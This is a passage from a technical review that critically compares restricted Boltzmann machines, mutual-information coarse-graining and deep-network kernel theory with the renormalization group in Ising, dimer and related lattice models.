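Iso, Shiba and Yokoo (2018), in *Scale-invariant Feature Extraction of Neural Network and Renormalization Group Flow*, trained RBMs on configurations of a 10 × 10 Ising lattice, 1,000 at each of 25 temperatures from 0 to 6. They then repeated the reconstruction step of contrastive divergence many times with each trained RBM, producing a sequence of configurations they call an RBM flow. To track the temperature along the flow, they used a second network trained on the same Ising configurations with the temperatures as labels.

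With 64 hidden units, a flow that began with fully ordered spins gave readings around T_c after a few rounds. A flow that began at T = 6 took about 50 rounds to reach T_c, and one that began at T = 2.25 stayed there. This flow therefore moves toward the critical temperature, whereas the RG flow moves away from it. The same happened in every machine with 100 hidden units or fewer. With 225 hidden units, the readings reached T_c after about ten rounds and then drifted above it.

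The training temperatures determine where the flow ends. Machines trained only on temperatures from 4 to 6 produced flows towards high temperature, and machines trained only on T = 0 produced flows towards zero. When Iso and colleagues trained on the full range except the two temperatures nearest T_c, the flow still went to T_c. They conjecture that critical configurations contain clusters of every size, and so combine the features of all the training temperatures.

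Some kind of attractor was to be expected, because drawing hidden and visible units in turn, the standard way to sample from an RBM, converges on the machine's own distribution from any starting point. This procedure keeps the number of spins at 100, so it does no coarse-graining. If the machine had fitted its training data perfectly, the temperatures would end up spread over the whole range from 0 to 6. The single peak near T_c is therefore a sign of imperfect fitting, but it is unclear why the peak lies there.

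Shiba Funai and Giataganas (2018), in *Thermodynamics and Feature Extraction by Machine Learning*, added a magnetic field to test whether RBM flows end at the RG fixed point or at the maximum of the specific heat (the energy needed to raise the temperature by one unit). Without a field, both are at T_c. In a field, the Ising model has no phase transition, but its specific heat still has a maximum at a finite temperature. They trained RBMs on 200 combinations of temperature and field, for a chain of 100 spins and for a 10 × 10 lattice. With nine hidden units, the flows ended close to the maximum of the specific heat for the given field and did not approach the non-critical fixed points of RG. With 25 or more hidden units, the flows drifted to high temperature instead. They concluded that the RBM's recognition of phase transitions need not be related to RG.

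### What the thermometer contributes

Both studies depend on a thermometer trained on Ising configurations. In *Restricted Boltzmann Machine Flows and The Critical Temperature of Ising models*, Veiga and Vicente (2020) reproduced the flow to T_c on 10 × 10 and 100 × 100 lattices, then trained RBMs on data with no information about the square lattice.

Their first substitute came from the mean-field approximation, in which each spin responds to the average of its neighbours and specific neighbours are not correlated. The critical temperature in this approximation is 4, but the flow still gave readings of about 2.27. The readings went to 2.27 again with the second substitute, which contained only perfectly ordered and completely random configurations. Finally, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, drawn anew at every round from a bell curve with the same mean and spread as the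 trained weights. This flow also ended at T_c.

The thermometer reads near T_c for a wide range of magnetizations. These flows ended in states with magnetizations from about 0.33 to 0.65, all within that range. Any procedure that disturbs ordered spins and partly aligns random ones will therefore appear to find the critical point. Veiga and Vicente conclude that the information about T_c comes from the thermometer, and that the flow towards T_c is an artefact in these cases. They did not repeat the experiment with a magnetic field, but the same objection probably applies there. The specific heat is greatest where order gives way to disorder, so a partly ordered state would get a reading near the maximum however it was produced.

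One piece of evidence from Iso and colleagues does not depend on the thermometer. They multiplied the weight matrix by its transpose to measure how strongly the machine links each pair of visible spins. In the machine trained on all temperatures, these links weakened with distance at a rate between those of machines trained only at T = 2 and only at T = 3. This is consistent with the machine having learned something about the critical point, but averaging over many temperatures could also give an intermediate rate.

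### Exponents and correlations

A critical exponent is a more demanding test than a temperature. Shiba Funai and Giataganas collected about 400,000 configurations from a flow without a magnetic field, sorted them by their thermometer readings, and fitted the magnetization to 0.931 |T − T_c|^0.126. The exponent is very close to the exact 1/8, but the prefactor is well below the exact infinite-lattice value of about 1.10. The sorting also weakens the result, because if the thermometer's readings depend largely on magnetization, sorting almost any set of configurations by them will recover the Ising curve.

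De Mello Koch and colleagues repeated the fit with more data (20,000 configurations at each of 60 temperatures). They also found 1/8, but only after 26 rounds, compared with nine in the earlier work. Their fit used three temperatures, one of them above T_c, where a large lattice has no magnetization and the power law does not apply.

They then measured how correlations between spins fall with distance. This is a better test because the thermometer is used only to select the configurations. The spin's scaling dimension was slightly below 1/8 at a thermometer reading of 2.2 and slightly above it at 2.3, as expected on either side of T_c. The energy's scaling dimension did not settle on a value at any of three temperatures, and its error bars were wider than the range of the plot. Ordinary Monte Carlo samples from a lattice of the same size gave 1.02 ± 0.04, so the small lattice did not cause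 the problem.

The mismatch in the energy is more serious than De Mello Koch and colleagues suggest when they interpret the results as agreement at large scales and disagreement at smaller ones. An RG step has to preserve the energy, because it is one of the model's two relevant quantities. The success with the spin is also limited evidence that the network performs RG, because an RBM that has learned to imitate Ising configurations should reproduce their strongest correlations without any coarse-graining.

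### One layer against one RG step

Testing the claim that each layer performs an RG step requires comparing the hidden units with block spins. De Mello Koch and colleagues took 30,000 configurations of a 32 × 32 lattice near T_c and passed them through two stacked RBMs with 256 and 64 hidden units. They also averaged the spins over 2 × 2 blocks twice, which gives 256 and then 64 block spins. They measured each hidden unit's correlation with every original spin.

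Each block spin correlated strongly with one compact patch of spins, and the patches were larger after the second step. The RBMs' hidden units also correlated strongly with patches of spins, although the machines had no information about which spins were neighbours. A measure of patch size fell with distance in much the same way for both methods. The RBM curves had an offset that de Mello Koch and colleagues could not explain, and on a 48 × 48 lattice some hidden units had several separate patches. *A Deep Dive into the Connections Between the Renormalization Group and Deep* later called the similarities in the two-dimensional model "compelling".

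Local patches are weak evidence of RG, however, because the data produce them almost regardless of what the hidden units do. Every spin in a critical lattice correlates with its surroundings, so even a hidden unit that merely copied one spin would have a bright patch. A layer whose units all copied spins from one corner of the lattice would show local patches while ignoring the rest. Receptive fields that grow with depth, as Mehta and Schwab reported, follow from stacking layers, since a unit in the second layer combines several units of the first. Couplings that change in the right direction, correct exponents for all the relevant quantities, and the loss of the same variables that RG discards would be stronger evidence, because an arbitrary local summary lacks them.

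In one test, RBMs changed the temperature of configurations in the opposite direction from RG. De Mello Koch and colleagues trained three stacked RBMs on critical 64 × 64 lattices, then fed in configurations at T = 2. RG would have made these colder, since 2 is below T_c, but the outputs of the first two layers both had high temperatures.

This failure is less informative than it looks. Reversing a hidden unit's sign, together with all its weights, leaves the machine's distribution of visible spins unchanged, so the sign is arbitrary. If about half the units have reversed signs, a perfectly ordered lattice looks random, and the thermometer gives it a high temperature. The benchmark was also doubtful. The block spins gave readings of about 2.3, 4.8 and 11 after one, two and three steps, from an input temperature that the paper lists as 2.7 in one place and T_c in another. Neither value fits,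 because the readings should not rise from T_c or fall at first from 2.7.

### Long-range interactions

All these experiments used a magnet in which only neighbours interact. In *Short sighted deep learning*, de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and colleagues (2020) repeated them on a square lattice where every pair of spins interacts with a strength of 1/r³, where r is the distance between them. No exact solution exists for this model, so they estimated its properties by Monte Carlo simulation on a 10 × 10 lattice. They located the critical temperature at 7.7 by requiring an energy dimension of 1, and at that temperature the spin's dimension was 0.53. Both dimensions are reasonable, because the standard theory of long-range magnets gives 1 and 0.5 for this interaction.

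An RBM with 100 visible and 81 hidden units, trained on temperatures from 0 to 14, did not reproduce these values from any starting point:

| Flow starts at | Spin dimension (expected 0.53) | Energy dimension (expected 1) | Final temperature (critical 7.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 0.175 | 0.25 | about 6 |
| T = 7.7 | near 0 | about 1.2 | 3.75 |
| T = 14 | negative | no stable value | stays high |

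A negative spin dimension is unphysical because it would mean correlations grow with distance. The end point also depended on the starting point, unlike in the nearest-neighbour model. A stack of three RBMs did no better. Its hidden units had irregular patches that did not grow from layer to layer, and its temperature readings fell from 12.5 to about 7.5, while those of the block spins rose from 6.25 to 7.5. De Mello Koch and colleagues concluded that the RBM's coarse-graining is not block-spin RG, and warned against drawing general conclusions from a single system.

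They offer two explanations. The first is that long-range interactions correlate distant spins more strongly, which makes locality harder for the network to detect. Their measurements contradict this. With a spin dimension of 0.53, the correlation at five spacings is 18 per cent of its value at one spacing, compared with 67 per cent in the nearest-neighbour model at T_c. Weaker correlations seem a likelier cause, because they give the hidden units less to find. The second explanation is that the RBM's energy has no parameters for correlations between two or more spins. But summing over the hidden units creates interactions among the visible ones, as can be seen by exchanging the layers in the previous section's formula for the hidden Hamiltonian.

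RBMs can represent long-range interactions. Aoki and Kobayashi (2017), in *Restricted Boltzmann Machines for the Long Range Ising Models*, tuned RBMs to reproduce one-dimensional long-range chains and found satisfactory agreement with an RG calculation. They tested how well the machine represents the chain and did not compare layers with RG steps.

### Relative entropy along steps and layers

*Towards quantifying information flows* (Erdmenger, Grosvenor and Jefferson, 2021) compares RG with feedforward networks, which pass values from layer to layer and have no joint energy. It computes the KL divergence (relative entropy) between the starting distribution and the distribution after each RG step or network layer.

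For the one-dimensional Ising chain, they repeatedly removed every other spin. The resulting distribution covers fewer spins than the original, so to compare the two they added a correction that amounts to replacing each removed spin with a fair coin flip. At coupling J = 1, their formula gives a divergence of 0.34, 0.45, 0.47 and 0.47 bits per original spin after one, two, three and four steps. The divergence levels off at a higher value when the coupling is stronger. For the square lattice they needed an approximation, which gave the same rising curve up to the critical coupling but failed above it, where the divergence could become negative.

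The networks had up to 30 layers, each with 784 units for images of handwritten digits or 1,024 for small greyscale photographs, and their weights started at random values. The divergence between the first layer and deeper ones again rose quickly and levelled off. Erdmenger and colleagues call the behaviour of the two systems qualitatively identical.

The rise is guaranteed for any system of spins, magnetic or not. Each step adds one bit for every spin it removes, minus the remaining uncertainty about those spins once the others are known. That uncertainty is at most one bit per spin, so the total cannot fall. Deleting spins at random would also raise it. The curve therefore measures how well the remaining spins predict the removed ones, not whether the procedure kept the relevant variables.

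The networks' curve has a similarly general explanation. Erdmenger and colleagues treat each layer as a bell-curve distribution. Its spread settles to a constant value after a number of layers, and a divergence that depends on this spread then levels off too. Training did not change the shape of the curve. Neither did the transition between random networks in which differences between inputs fade with depth and those in which they grow, although this transition strongly affects how deep a network one can train. Because the divergence could decrease when layers became narrower, the study gave all layers the same width, so the networks did not reduce the number of variables as RG does.

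A shared monotone curve shows that both processes move away from their starting point and settle down. Almost any repeated operation with a stable end state could produce such a curve, although a curve that never settled would have counted against the analogy. Erdmenger and colleagues describe the resemblance as structural, say that it does not explain how networks learn, and call for more refined measures.

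### What the network discards

De Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and de Mello Koch (2020), in *Why Unsupervised Deep Networks Generalize*, came closest to checking which variables a network removes. They trained an RBM with 1,600 hidden units, and therefore 10.24 million weights, on 40,000 configurations of an 80 × 80 Ising lattice at T = 4. They then applied a singular value decomposition, which splits the weight matrix into independent patterns of visible spins, each paired with a pattern of hidden units and a number that measures how strongly the two are linked.

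Only a small fraction of the patterns had strong links. The most strongly linked patterns were smooth waves across the lattice, and the matching hidden patterns were the same waves on the coarser grid. The most weakly linked contained variations at every wavelength. The network thus keeps the slow variations and drops the rapid ones, as RG does near the fixed point of a Gaussian field. The link strengths also nearly matched those of block averaging, after de Mello Koch and colleagues let the blocks overlap and chose the block size that gave the best agreement.

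They found similar structure in autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, trained on handwritten digits and on photographs of flowers and clouds. Starting from weights computed directly from the data cut training time to between a quarter and a hundredth of the usual. They propose that networks with far more weights than training examples still perform well on new data because the weights reduce to a few effective parameters, about 0.3 per cent of the total.

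This is better evidence than local patches because it concerns what the network loses. But a much simpler method would find the same waves. In data with the same statistics at every site, the directions of greatest variance are waves, and when neighbours tend to agree, the longest waves vary most. Any compression that keeps the most variance will therefore keep them, whether or not they matter at long distances. The test is also easier because at T = 4 the correlation length is only about 1.1 lattice spacings, which leaves almost no long-range structure for the network to preserve or lose. The dimer model in the next section is a harder test because its strongest variations are not the ones that matter at long distances.

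## Selecting what to keep by information shared with distant regions

RG keeps the information that matters at long distances, whereas an RBM trained to minimise the KL divergence keeps whatever helps it reproduce its data. In *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017) turned RG's criterion into a training objective. They take a small region V of a system and look for a coarse variable H, computed from V alone, that has as much mutual information as possible with the distant environment E. They call this quantity the real-space mutual information (RSMI).

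The calculation leaves out a buffer between V and E that is about as wide as V. Without it, correlations between V and its immediate neighbours would dominate, and these are short-range, like those inside V. In the Ising chain at J = 1, a buffer of seven spins reduces the information that a spin at the edge of V shares with the nearest spin in E from 0.47 bits to about 0.009 bits.

### The algorithm

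The algorithm takes Monte Carlo samples of the system as input and does not receive the Hamiltonian. It uses three RBMs to estimate and maximise the mutual information I(H;E). The first two are trained by contrastive divergence, one to learn the joint distribution of V and E and the other to learn the distribution of V alone. The weights of the third define the coarse-graining rule P(h|v), the probability of each value of H for a given configuration of V, and training adjusts them to raise I(H;E). KL training is therefore still used, but only to estimate probabilities, not to determine what H should be.

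The objective contains the logarithm of an average, which is slow to compute, so Koch-Janusz and Ringel replace it with the average of the logarithm. This can only lower the estimate. Once the weights converge, the program tiles the lattice with copies of V and draws a value of H for each tile, producing samples of a smaller system. These samples become the input for the next step, which learns its own rule from scratch.

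Koch-Janusz and Ringel accept that every choice of weights gives a formally exact RG step, as in Chung and Kao's repaired version of the RBM mapping. The weights determine whether the resulting Hamiltonian is useful, with a few short-range couplings instead of a great many long-range ones. They argue that maximising the shared information favours useful Hamiltonians, because it makes H depend on the combinations of spins that correlate most strongly with distant regions.

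### Block spins and a flow in the right direction

For a 2 × 2 block of the two-dimensional Ising model and a single hidden unit, the trained weights were equal on all four spins, which is Kadanoff's majority rule. With four hidden units, each unit coupled to a different spin, so no information was lost. On 4 × 4 and 6 × 6 blocks, the weights concentrated on the edge of the block. In a magnet with short-range interactions, only the edge spins interact directly with spins outside the block, so a limited number of hidden units keeps the most information about distant regions by recording the edge spins.

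Koch-Janusz and Ringel then iterated the procedure on lattices of 128, 64, 32 and 16 spins a side. They estimated the temperature at each size from the mutual information, calibrated on the first lattice, and checked it against a second thermometer based on correlations between spins. Samples that started below the critical temperature became colder with each step, and samples that started above it became hotter, which is the direction of the RG flow. The thermometer artefact that Veiga and Vicente found would not produce this pattern.

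The point where the flow changes direction gave the critical temperature to within 1 per cent, though this figure partly reflects the experiment's resolution, since the starting inverse temperatures on the disordered side were 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 of the critical value. The flow also gave the exponent ν, which describes how fast the correlation length grows near the transition, as 1.0 ± 0.15, where the exact value is 1. This means that an offset from the critical temperature grows by a factor between 1.8 and 2.3 at each doubling of scale. The exact factor is 2, and Landau's theory would give 4. The measurement, from 5,000 samples per temperature, is loose by the standards of the field, but it tests the rate of flow, which observing local receptive fields cannot do.

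### The dimer test

Since the Ising model is an easy test, Koch-Janusz and Ringel also used the dimer model. A dimer covers one edge of a square lattice, and every vertex must belong to exactly one dimer. All such coverings are equally likely, so the constraint alone defines the model, with no energy term.

To find the right large-scale variables, which are not dimers, physicists assign a height to every square of the lattice. They colour the vertices like a chessboard and move from square to square, clockwise around black vertices and anticlockwise around white ones. The height falls by 3 when they cross a dimer and rises by 1 when they cross an empty edge. Each vertex has one dimer and three empty edges, so the changes around it add up to zero and the heights are consistent.

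In a staggered covering, parallel dimers are offset like bricks in a wall, and the height changes by 4 over every two columns, so the surface has a steady slope. In a columnar covering, the dimers sit side by side in stacks, the height changes cancel, and the surface is flat on average. Physicists call the slope an electric field because the one-dimer rule makes it obey the same law as an electric field in a region without charges. Over long distances the height behaves like the Gaussian field with only its gradient term, so the coarse variables worth keeping are the slowly varying parts of the electric field.

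Koch-Janusz and Ringel also added decoy spins to the vertices and faces of the lattice. They coupled these spins strongly in pairs, with no link to the dimers or to any other pair. The spins form a conspicuous regular pattern, but each affects only its partner.

The RSMI network with two hidden units, trained on 8 × 8 regions of this mixture, learned staggered patterns. One unit measured the vertical field and the other measured the sum of the vertical and horizontal fields. With four hidden units, the network learned further sums and differences of the two fields. The weights on the planted spins were zero. Unlike the Ising filters, the staggered patterns spread evenly over the whole region. The two results are consistent because adding up a slope across a region gives the difference in height between its edges.

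An ordinary RBM trained by contrastive divergence on the same data did the reverse. When it had few hidden units, they responded to individual pairs of planted spins. Units responded to dimers only when there were more than enough to cover all the pairs, and those units responded to patterns closer to the columnar covering, whose average field is zero. Koch-Janusz and Ringel describe these dimer filters as orthogonal to those found by maximizing mutual information.

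Their supplement explains the preference for the pairs by their regularity, since the same pairs fluctuate together in every sample while dimer textures vary. By the accounting in the previous sections, two tightly coupled spins have about one bit of entropy between them, but an RBM without a hidden unit for them can only treat them as independent, with two bits. Adding one hidden unit therefore lowers the KL divergence by nearly one bit, a reduction that few dimer patterns can match. Yet the pair shares no information with the environment. Keeping only these hidden units as the coarse system would discard all of the dimers in the first step and leave a collection of unrelated spins.

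This refutes the general claim that a network performs RG because it is an RBM trained on the KL divergence. The algebraic identity T = H − E still holds, and the two objectives may still agree on a particular system, as they roughly do on the Ising model. The failure also requires a small hidden layer, but a coarse-graining step always has one. Koch-Janusz and Ringel agree with Lin and Tegmark that fitting the data's distribution does not in general give RG, but point out that specifying a network includes choosing its cost function, and that a different cost function does give RG.

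### Why the coarse description stays simple

The argument that shared information favours short-range couplings was at first largely intuitive. Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues proved a version of it in *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (2018). If a one-dimensional system is cut into blocks large enough that only neighbouring blocks interact, fixing the configuration of one block V makes everything to its left independent of everything to its right. If H retains all the information V contained about the environment E, so that I(H;E) = I(V;E), then learning the rest of V adds no information about E once H is known. Fixing H alone therefore makes the two sides independent.

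The coarse Hamiltonian therefore cannot contain a term that couples the left side directly to the right. This holds for any block, so the step does not lengthen the range of the interactions. In higher dimensions, a similar argument works with a surface of blocks that divides the system in two.

The theorem's condition is demanding. A single coarse spin usually cannot hold everything a block knows about its surroundings, and the theorem does not cover a rule that keeps 90 per cent. Nor is the condition necessary, as the Ising chain shows. Take blocks of two spins, one coarse spin per block and a buffer of one spin on each side. The chain is simple enough to calculate how much of the block's information about the environment each rule keeps:

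| Coupling J | Decimation | Majority rule (ties broken at random) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 76% | 74% |

Decimation falls well short of 100 per cent in both rows, yet it produces a chain with only nearest-neighbour coupling. Lenggenhager and colleagues studied the cases between these rules at J = 0.1 by varying how much weight each of the two spins has in determining the coarse one. They compared the shared information with the relative size of two unwanted couplings, one between next-nearest neighbours and one among four spins at once. When the coarse spin depended strongly on the block, both couplings vanished where the information was greatest. This is good evidence for the general principle in one exactly solvable model, but they have no proof that the unwanted couplings shrink steadily as the information rises.

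Their comparison also explains why the best rule changes with dimension. In a chain, the two spins of a block face different environments, one on the left and one on the right. The sum of the two spins can be −2, 0 or 2, and a single binary spin cannot distinguish all three values. The majority rule is therefore based on a more informative quantity than decimation, but it loses much of that information in the encoding. In two dimensions, the four spins of a block all border the same connected environment, and ties are less common. In a small model of this case, with four spins coupled to one environmental variable, the majority rule kept more information than decimation at every coupling strength. This is consistent with the block spins that Koch-Janusz and Ringel's network found and with the known failure of decimation on the square lattice.

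Lenggenhager and colleagues extended the analysis to disordered magnets, whose couplings vary randomly across the material. Coarse-graining normally creates correlations between couplings that were independent, which complicates every later step. The researchers checked every possible arrangement of a 16-spin chain with randomly missing bonds and found that these correlations also disappeared when the coarse-graining kept the most information shared with distant regions.

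### The information bottleneck

RSMI is a special case of an older problem in compression theory. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek's information bottleneck looks for a code H that compresses a variable V while preserving what V reveals about a second variable E, the relevance variable. It chooses the probabilities P(h|v) that minimise

I(V;H) − β I(H;E).

The first term penalizes all the information the code keeps about V. The second rewards the part of that information that concerns E, and β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. RSMI drops the first term, which corresponds to letting β go to infinity, and instead limits the code by fixing the number of values that H can take.

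Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, asked what the best code records when V and E are parts of a physical system. They considered a critical system with short-range interactions on a long cylinder of circumference L. V and E are two sections of the cylinder, separated by a buffer of length L_B. Along a cylinder, the correlations of a quantity with scaling dimension Δ fall exponentially, by a factor e^(−2πΔ/L) per lattice spacing. The quantity with the lowest scaling dimension therefore survives a long buffer best, and after a sufficient distance it accounts for practically all the remaining correlation. The joint distribution then takes a very simple form:

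P(v|e) = P(v) [1 + ε r_v r_e], with ε = e^(−2πΔL_B/L).

Here r_v is a single number computed from the row of V that faces the buffer, and r_e is its counterpart in E. Each has mean zero and variance one. For the Ising model, r_v is the magnetization of that row. Everything else about the configuration of V drops out, because it has no bearing on E. Substituting this into the bottleneck's equations gives the optimal code

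P(h|v) ∝ P(h) exp(β ε² r_v ⟨r_v⟩ₕ),

where ⟨r_v⟩ₕ is the average of r_v over the configurations that the code assigns to h. The configuration v enters only through r_v. At strong compression, the information-theoretic notion of relevance thus picks out the operator that is most relevant in the RG sense, "operator" being the field theorist's word for a local quantity such as the magnetization or the energy. The derivation assumes a long buffer and a single operator with the lowest dimension.

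### Thresholds for new features

A curious feature of the bottleneck is that the best code is empty until β reaches a definite value. The reason lies in the exchange rate. Information about V costs one unit per bit. For a code that records very little, at most a fraction ε² of each bit is also information about E, because the mutual information between weakly correlated variables grows as the square of their correlation. Recording anything at all therefore pays only when βε² exceeds one. The first threshold is at

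β = 1/ε² = e^(4πΔL_B/L).

Just above the threshold, a two-valued H starts to lean towards the sign of r_v, and the dependence strengthens as the square root of the distance from the threshold, like the magnetization in Landau's theory. Gordon and colleagues solved the bottleneck equations numerically for the critical Ising model and found that the code began to carry information at the predicted β and followed the magnetization of the edge row as the formula requires. Their cylinder was only three sites around, so this checks the algebra but provides little evidence about large systems.

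The factor e^(−4πΔL_B/L) shows how strongly a buffer separates one operator from another. When the buffer is as long as the circumference (L_B = L), the factor is about 0.21 for the Ising magnetization, with Δ = 1/8, and about 0.0000035 for the energy, with Δ = 1.

| Buffer length | Factor for magnetization | Factor for energy | First threshold in β |
|---|---|---|---|
| L/2 | 0.46 | 0.0019 | 2.2 |
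| L | 0.21 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.8 |
| 2L | 0.043 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 23 |

Lengthening the buffer improves the separation enormously, but it also weakens the signal of the operator one wants to find.

As β rises further, the code passes more thresholds and begins to distinguish something new at each one. Gordon and colleagues' formula covers only the first, where an empty code becomes unstable. By the second, the code already tracks the magnetization. The derivation also neglects all operators except the leading one. The second threshold therefore can't be found by inverting the energy's factor in the table, which would put it near β = 290,000 for a buffer of length L. A later threshold could bring a finer record of the magnetization, distinguishing strong from weak as well as up from down, before the code records the energy. For a Gaussian field, a separate calculation gives the whole sequence of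 thresholds.

Gordon and colleagues also showed that, between the first and second thresholds, the optimal code respects the symmetries of the system, provided H has enough values. In the Ising model, for instance, flipping every spin swaps the two values of H. If H has too few values, the code may break a symmetry, as in an example they constructed with a fourfold symmetry and a two-valued H.

### Faster estimates and new operators

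The 2017 algorithm was slow, and its approximations were hard to control. In *Statistical physics through the lens of real-space mutual information*, Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues (2021) replaced its three RBMs with two networks that train together. One turns V into H. The other, called the critic, scores pairs (h, e). In each round, it compares a batch of pairs in which h and e come from the same sample with pairs in which they come from different samples. How well it tells the two kinds apart gives a rigorous lower bound on I(H;E), the information H and E share. Both networks adjust their weights to raise that bound. The estimate takes about 30 seconds and is three to four orders of magnitude faster than before.

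Their companion paper, *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021), applied the method to the Ising model. Below T_c, H shared exactly one bit with the environment however wide the buffer was, because distant regions of an ordered magnet point in the same direction. Above T_c, the shared information fell exponentially as the buffer widened, and at T = 4 it was indistinguishable from zero after two sites. The optimal filter was uniform at low temperature, random at high temperature and concentrated on the block's edge near T_c.

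The method also handled dimers that attract each other when side by side. Below a temperature of about 0.65, these settle into one of four columnar arrangements, and the estimated shared information was two bits, the correct value for four possibilities. At high temperature, the best filters were again the staggered electric-field ones. At intermediate temperatures, the best filters responded to plaquettes, squares of the lattice with two parallel dimers. From the correlations of the plaquette filters at very high temperature, Gökmen and colleagues obtained a scaling dimension of 1.00037, where theory predicts 1.

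That number complicates the original dimer test. The electric field is the gradient of a height with scaling dimension zero, so the field's dimension is also 1. For dimers without attraction, plaquette correlations therefore decay no faster than field correlations. Plaquette filters are also the ones that distinguish the four columnar arrangements. The columnar-like patterns that KL training found may carry long-range information even though their average field is zero, so their orthogonality to the field filters is weaker evidence than it seems. The planted spins are the decisive part of the test because, by construction, they share no information with distant regions.

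*Machine Learning the Operator Content of the Critical Self-Dual Ising-Higgs Gauge Model* (Oppenheim, Koch-Janusz and colleagues, 2023) extended the estimator to find less relevant operators by removing the leading ones in turn, and applied it to a disputed phase transition in a three-dimensional lattice model. One conjecture about the transition's universality class required an operator with a scaling dimension of exactly 2. The method found such an operator, at 2.02 ± 0.03, in a comparison model known to contain one. In the disputed model, the next operators after the two leading ones had a dimension of 2.20 ± 0.06 and matched the spatial derivatives of the most relevant operator. Not finding the conjectured operator is weaker evidence than finding it would have been, but the method did detect these less relevant operators, which should be harder to detect than the missing one.

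The most recent application, *Improving CFT Operators Using Machine Learning* (Oppenheim, Gazit and Ringel, 2026), compares the accuracy of learned operators, each a function of 37 neighbouring spins, with that of the standard lattice definitions. For the energy in the Ising model, the learned operator gave a scaling dimension of 1.000 ± 0.001 and the standard one 1.008 ± 0.005. The gain was larger in the three-state Potts model, a magnet whose spins take three values. There the exact value is 0.8, and the learned operator gave 0.797 ± 0.002 and the standard one 0.838 ± 0.003. The learned operators again put most of their weight on the edge of their region, although this has been proved only for infinitely long cylinders. Explicit polynomials in the spins needed thousands of terms to match their performance.

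### What someone still has to choose

RSMI answers much of Lin and Tegmark's objection that coarse-graining is a kind of supervised learning, because it uses unlabeled samples and its relevance variable is another part of the same system. It also needs no Hamiltonian. Gökmen and colleagues located a phase transition in a model of particles that aggregate and break apart, a non-equilibrium system with no Boltzmann distribution. *Compression theory for inhomogeneous systems* (2023) extends the estimator from regular lattices to arbitrary fixed networks of sites.

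The user must still decide what counts as the environment. Making E the distant part of the system reflects the physicist's interest in large-scale behaviour, and the width of the buffer sets the scale. Gökmen and colleagues recommend a buffer wide enough for the correlations of the second most relevant operator to fall below the sampling noise, but narrow enough for those of the leading operator to stay above it. They find that a dozen sites are often enough to identify the operators, though measuring their dimensions accurately takes larger systems. The user also chooses the size of V and the number and type of values that H may take, and the comparison of decimation with the majority rule shows that these choices can change the answer.

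The planted spins show that what the network keeps depends strongly on the choice of E. Without a buffer, a pair straddling the edge of V would share nearly one bit with the environment, and training would favor recording it. Predicting the planted spins themselves would require a different E, and for that purpose the electric field would be noise.

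## Renormalization of a network's kernels and training

The experiments on magnets looked for RG in how a network's layers summarise their input. A theorist can also treat the network itself as the physical system and remove parts of its description. Greenspan and colleagues make a similar distinction. They call renormalization implicit when the coarse-graining arises from the model's own training, as in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in small steps, and explicit when an analyst applies it afterwards to interpret the model. In most of the work in this section, a theorist does the coarse-graining to predict how networks train and how fast their errors fall. Such a calculation can be correct even for a network that forms no abstractions.

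Spins in a magnet are separated by distances, but a network has no obvious equivalent of distance. For each theory, researchers therefore have to choose what to treat as length, which variables to remove and what makes a quantity relevant.

### Random networks, layer by layer

In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a book based on research with Boris Hanin, Roberts and Yaida (2021) use depth as the scale. They start from a network at initialisation, when its weights are random, and calculate the statistics of each layer from those of the layer before. The variables they remove are those of the earlier layers.

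Let z be the weighted sum that a neuron receives, and let σ be the nonlinear function that turns z into the neuron's output. The weights have variance C_W/n, where n is the number of neurons in a layer (its width), and the added constants have variance C_b. The kernel K(x,x′) is the average of z(x)z(x′) over the random weights, and it measures how similar the layer treats the inputs x and x′ as being. In a very wide layer z follows a bell curve, so the kernel is a complete description, and it obeys

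K′(x,x′) = C_b + C_W ⟨σ(z(x)) σ(z(x′))⟩,

where the average uses the kernel K of the previous layer.

The recursion is simple for ReLU, which passes positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The positive half of a zero-mean Gaussian contributes half its variance, so ⟨σ²⟩ = K/2. With C_b = 0, each layer multiplies the kernel of a single input by C_W/2. The kernel stays constant with depth at C_W = 2. Over 50 layers, it grows 117-fold at C_W = 2.2 and falls to half a per cent of its starting value at C_W = 1.8. The offset of C_W from 2 behaves like a relevant coupling, because its effect compounds with depth. Roberts and Yaida call the tuned setting criticality, by analogy with a magnet at its critical temperature. A deep network far from criticality is hard to train because its signals explode or vanish.

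They also sort activation functions into universality classes. Tanh and sine are in the same class, in which the critical kernel shrinks slowly towards zero (for tanh, roughly as one over twice the depth). The sigmoid has no critical setting.

The same recursion shows what happens to two different inputs. Let c be the cosine of the angle between them as a layer represents them. At the critical setting for ReLU, the next layer has

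c′ = [√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)]/π.

Two inputs at right angles (c = 0) have cosines of 0.32, 0.49, 0.60, 0.68 and 0.74 after one to five further layers, so an untrained deep network makes unrelated inputs more and more alike. This is a coarse-graining because it erases differences, but it does not select which differences to erase. The formula depends only on the angle, so a pair of cat photographs and a pair of static patches that start at the same angle end up with the same cosine.

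These results hold exactly only at infinite width. In a layer of finite width n, the average over neurons varies from one random network to the next. For ReLU, ⟨σ⁴⟩ = 3K²/2 and ⟨σ²⟩² = K²/4, so one layer adds a relative variance of 5/n to the kernel, and L layers add about 5L/n. With 1,000 neurons per layer and 10 layers, the kernel's relative variance is about 5 per cent. With 1,000 layers of the same width, the fluctuations compound and the variance is more than a hundred times the squared mean.

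The ratio of depth to width, L/n, therefore controls the theory. Roberts and Yaida distinguish three regimes. When L/n is close to zero, neurons do not interact, and the hidden layers keep their random representations throughout training. When the ratio is small but not negligible, a first-order correction in 1/n describes the network well, including how it learns representations. When the ratio is large, networks differ so much from one random initialization to the next that no effective description exists. Roberts and Yaida say they checked these formulas experimentally in private, but they do not publish the results and invite readers to repeat the experiments.

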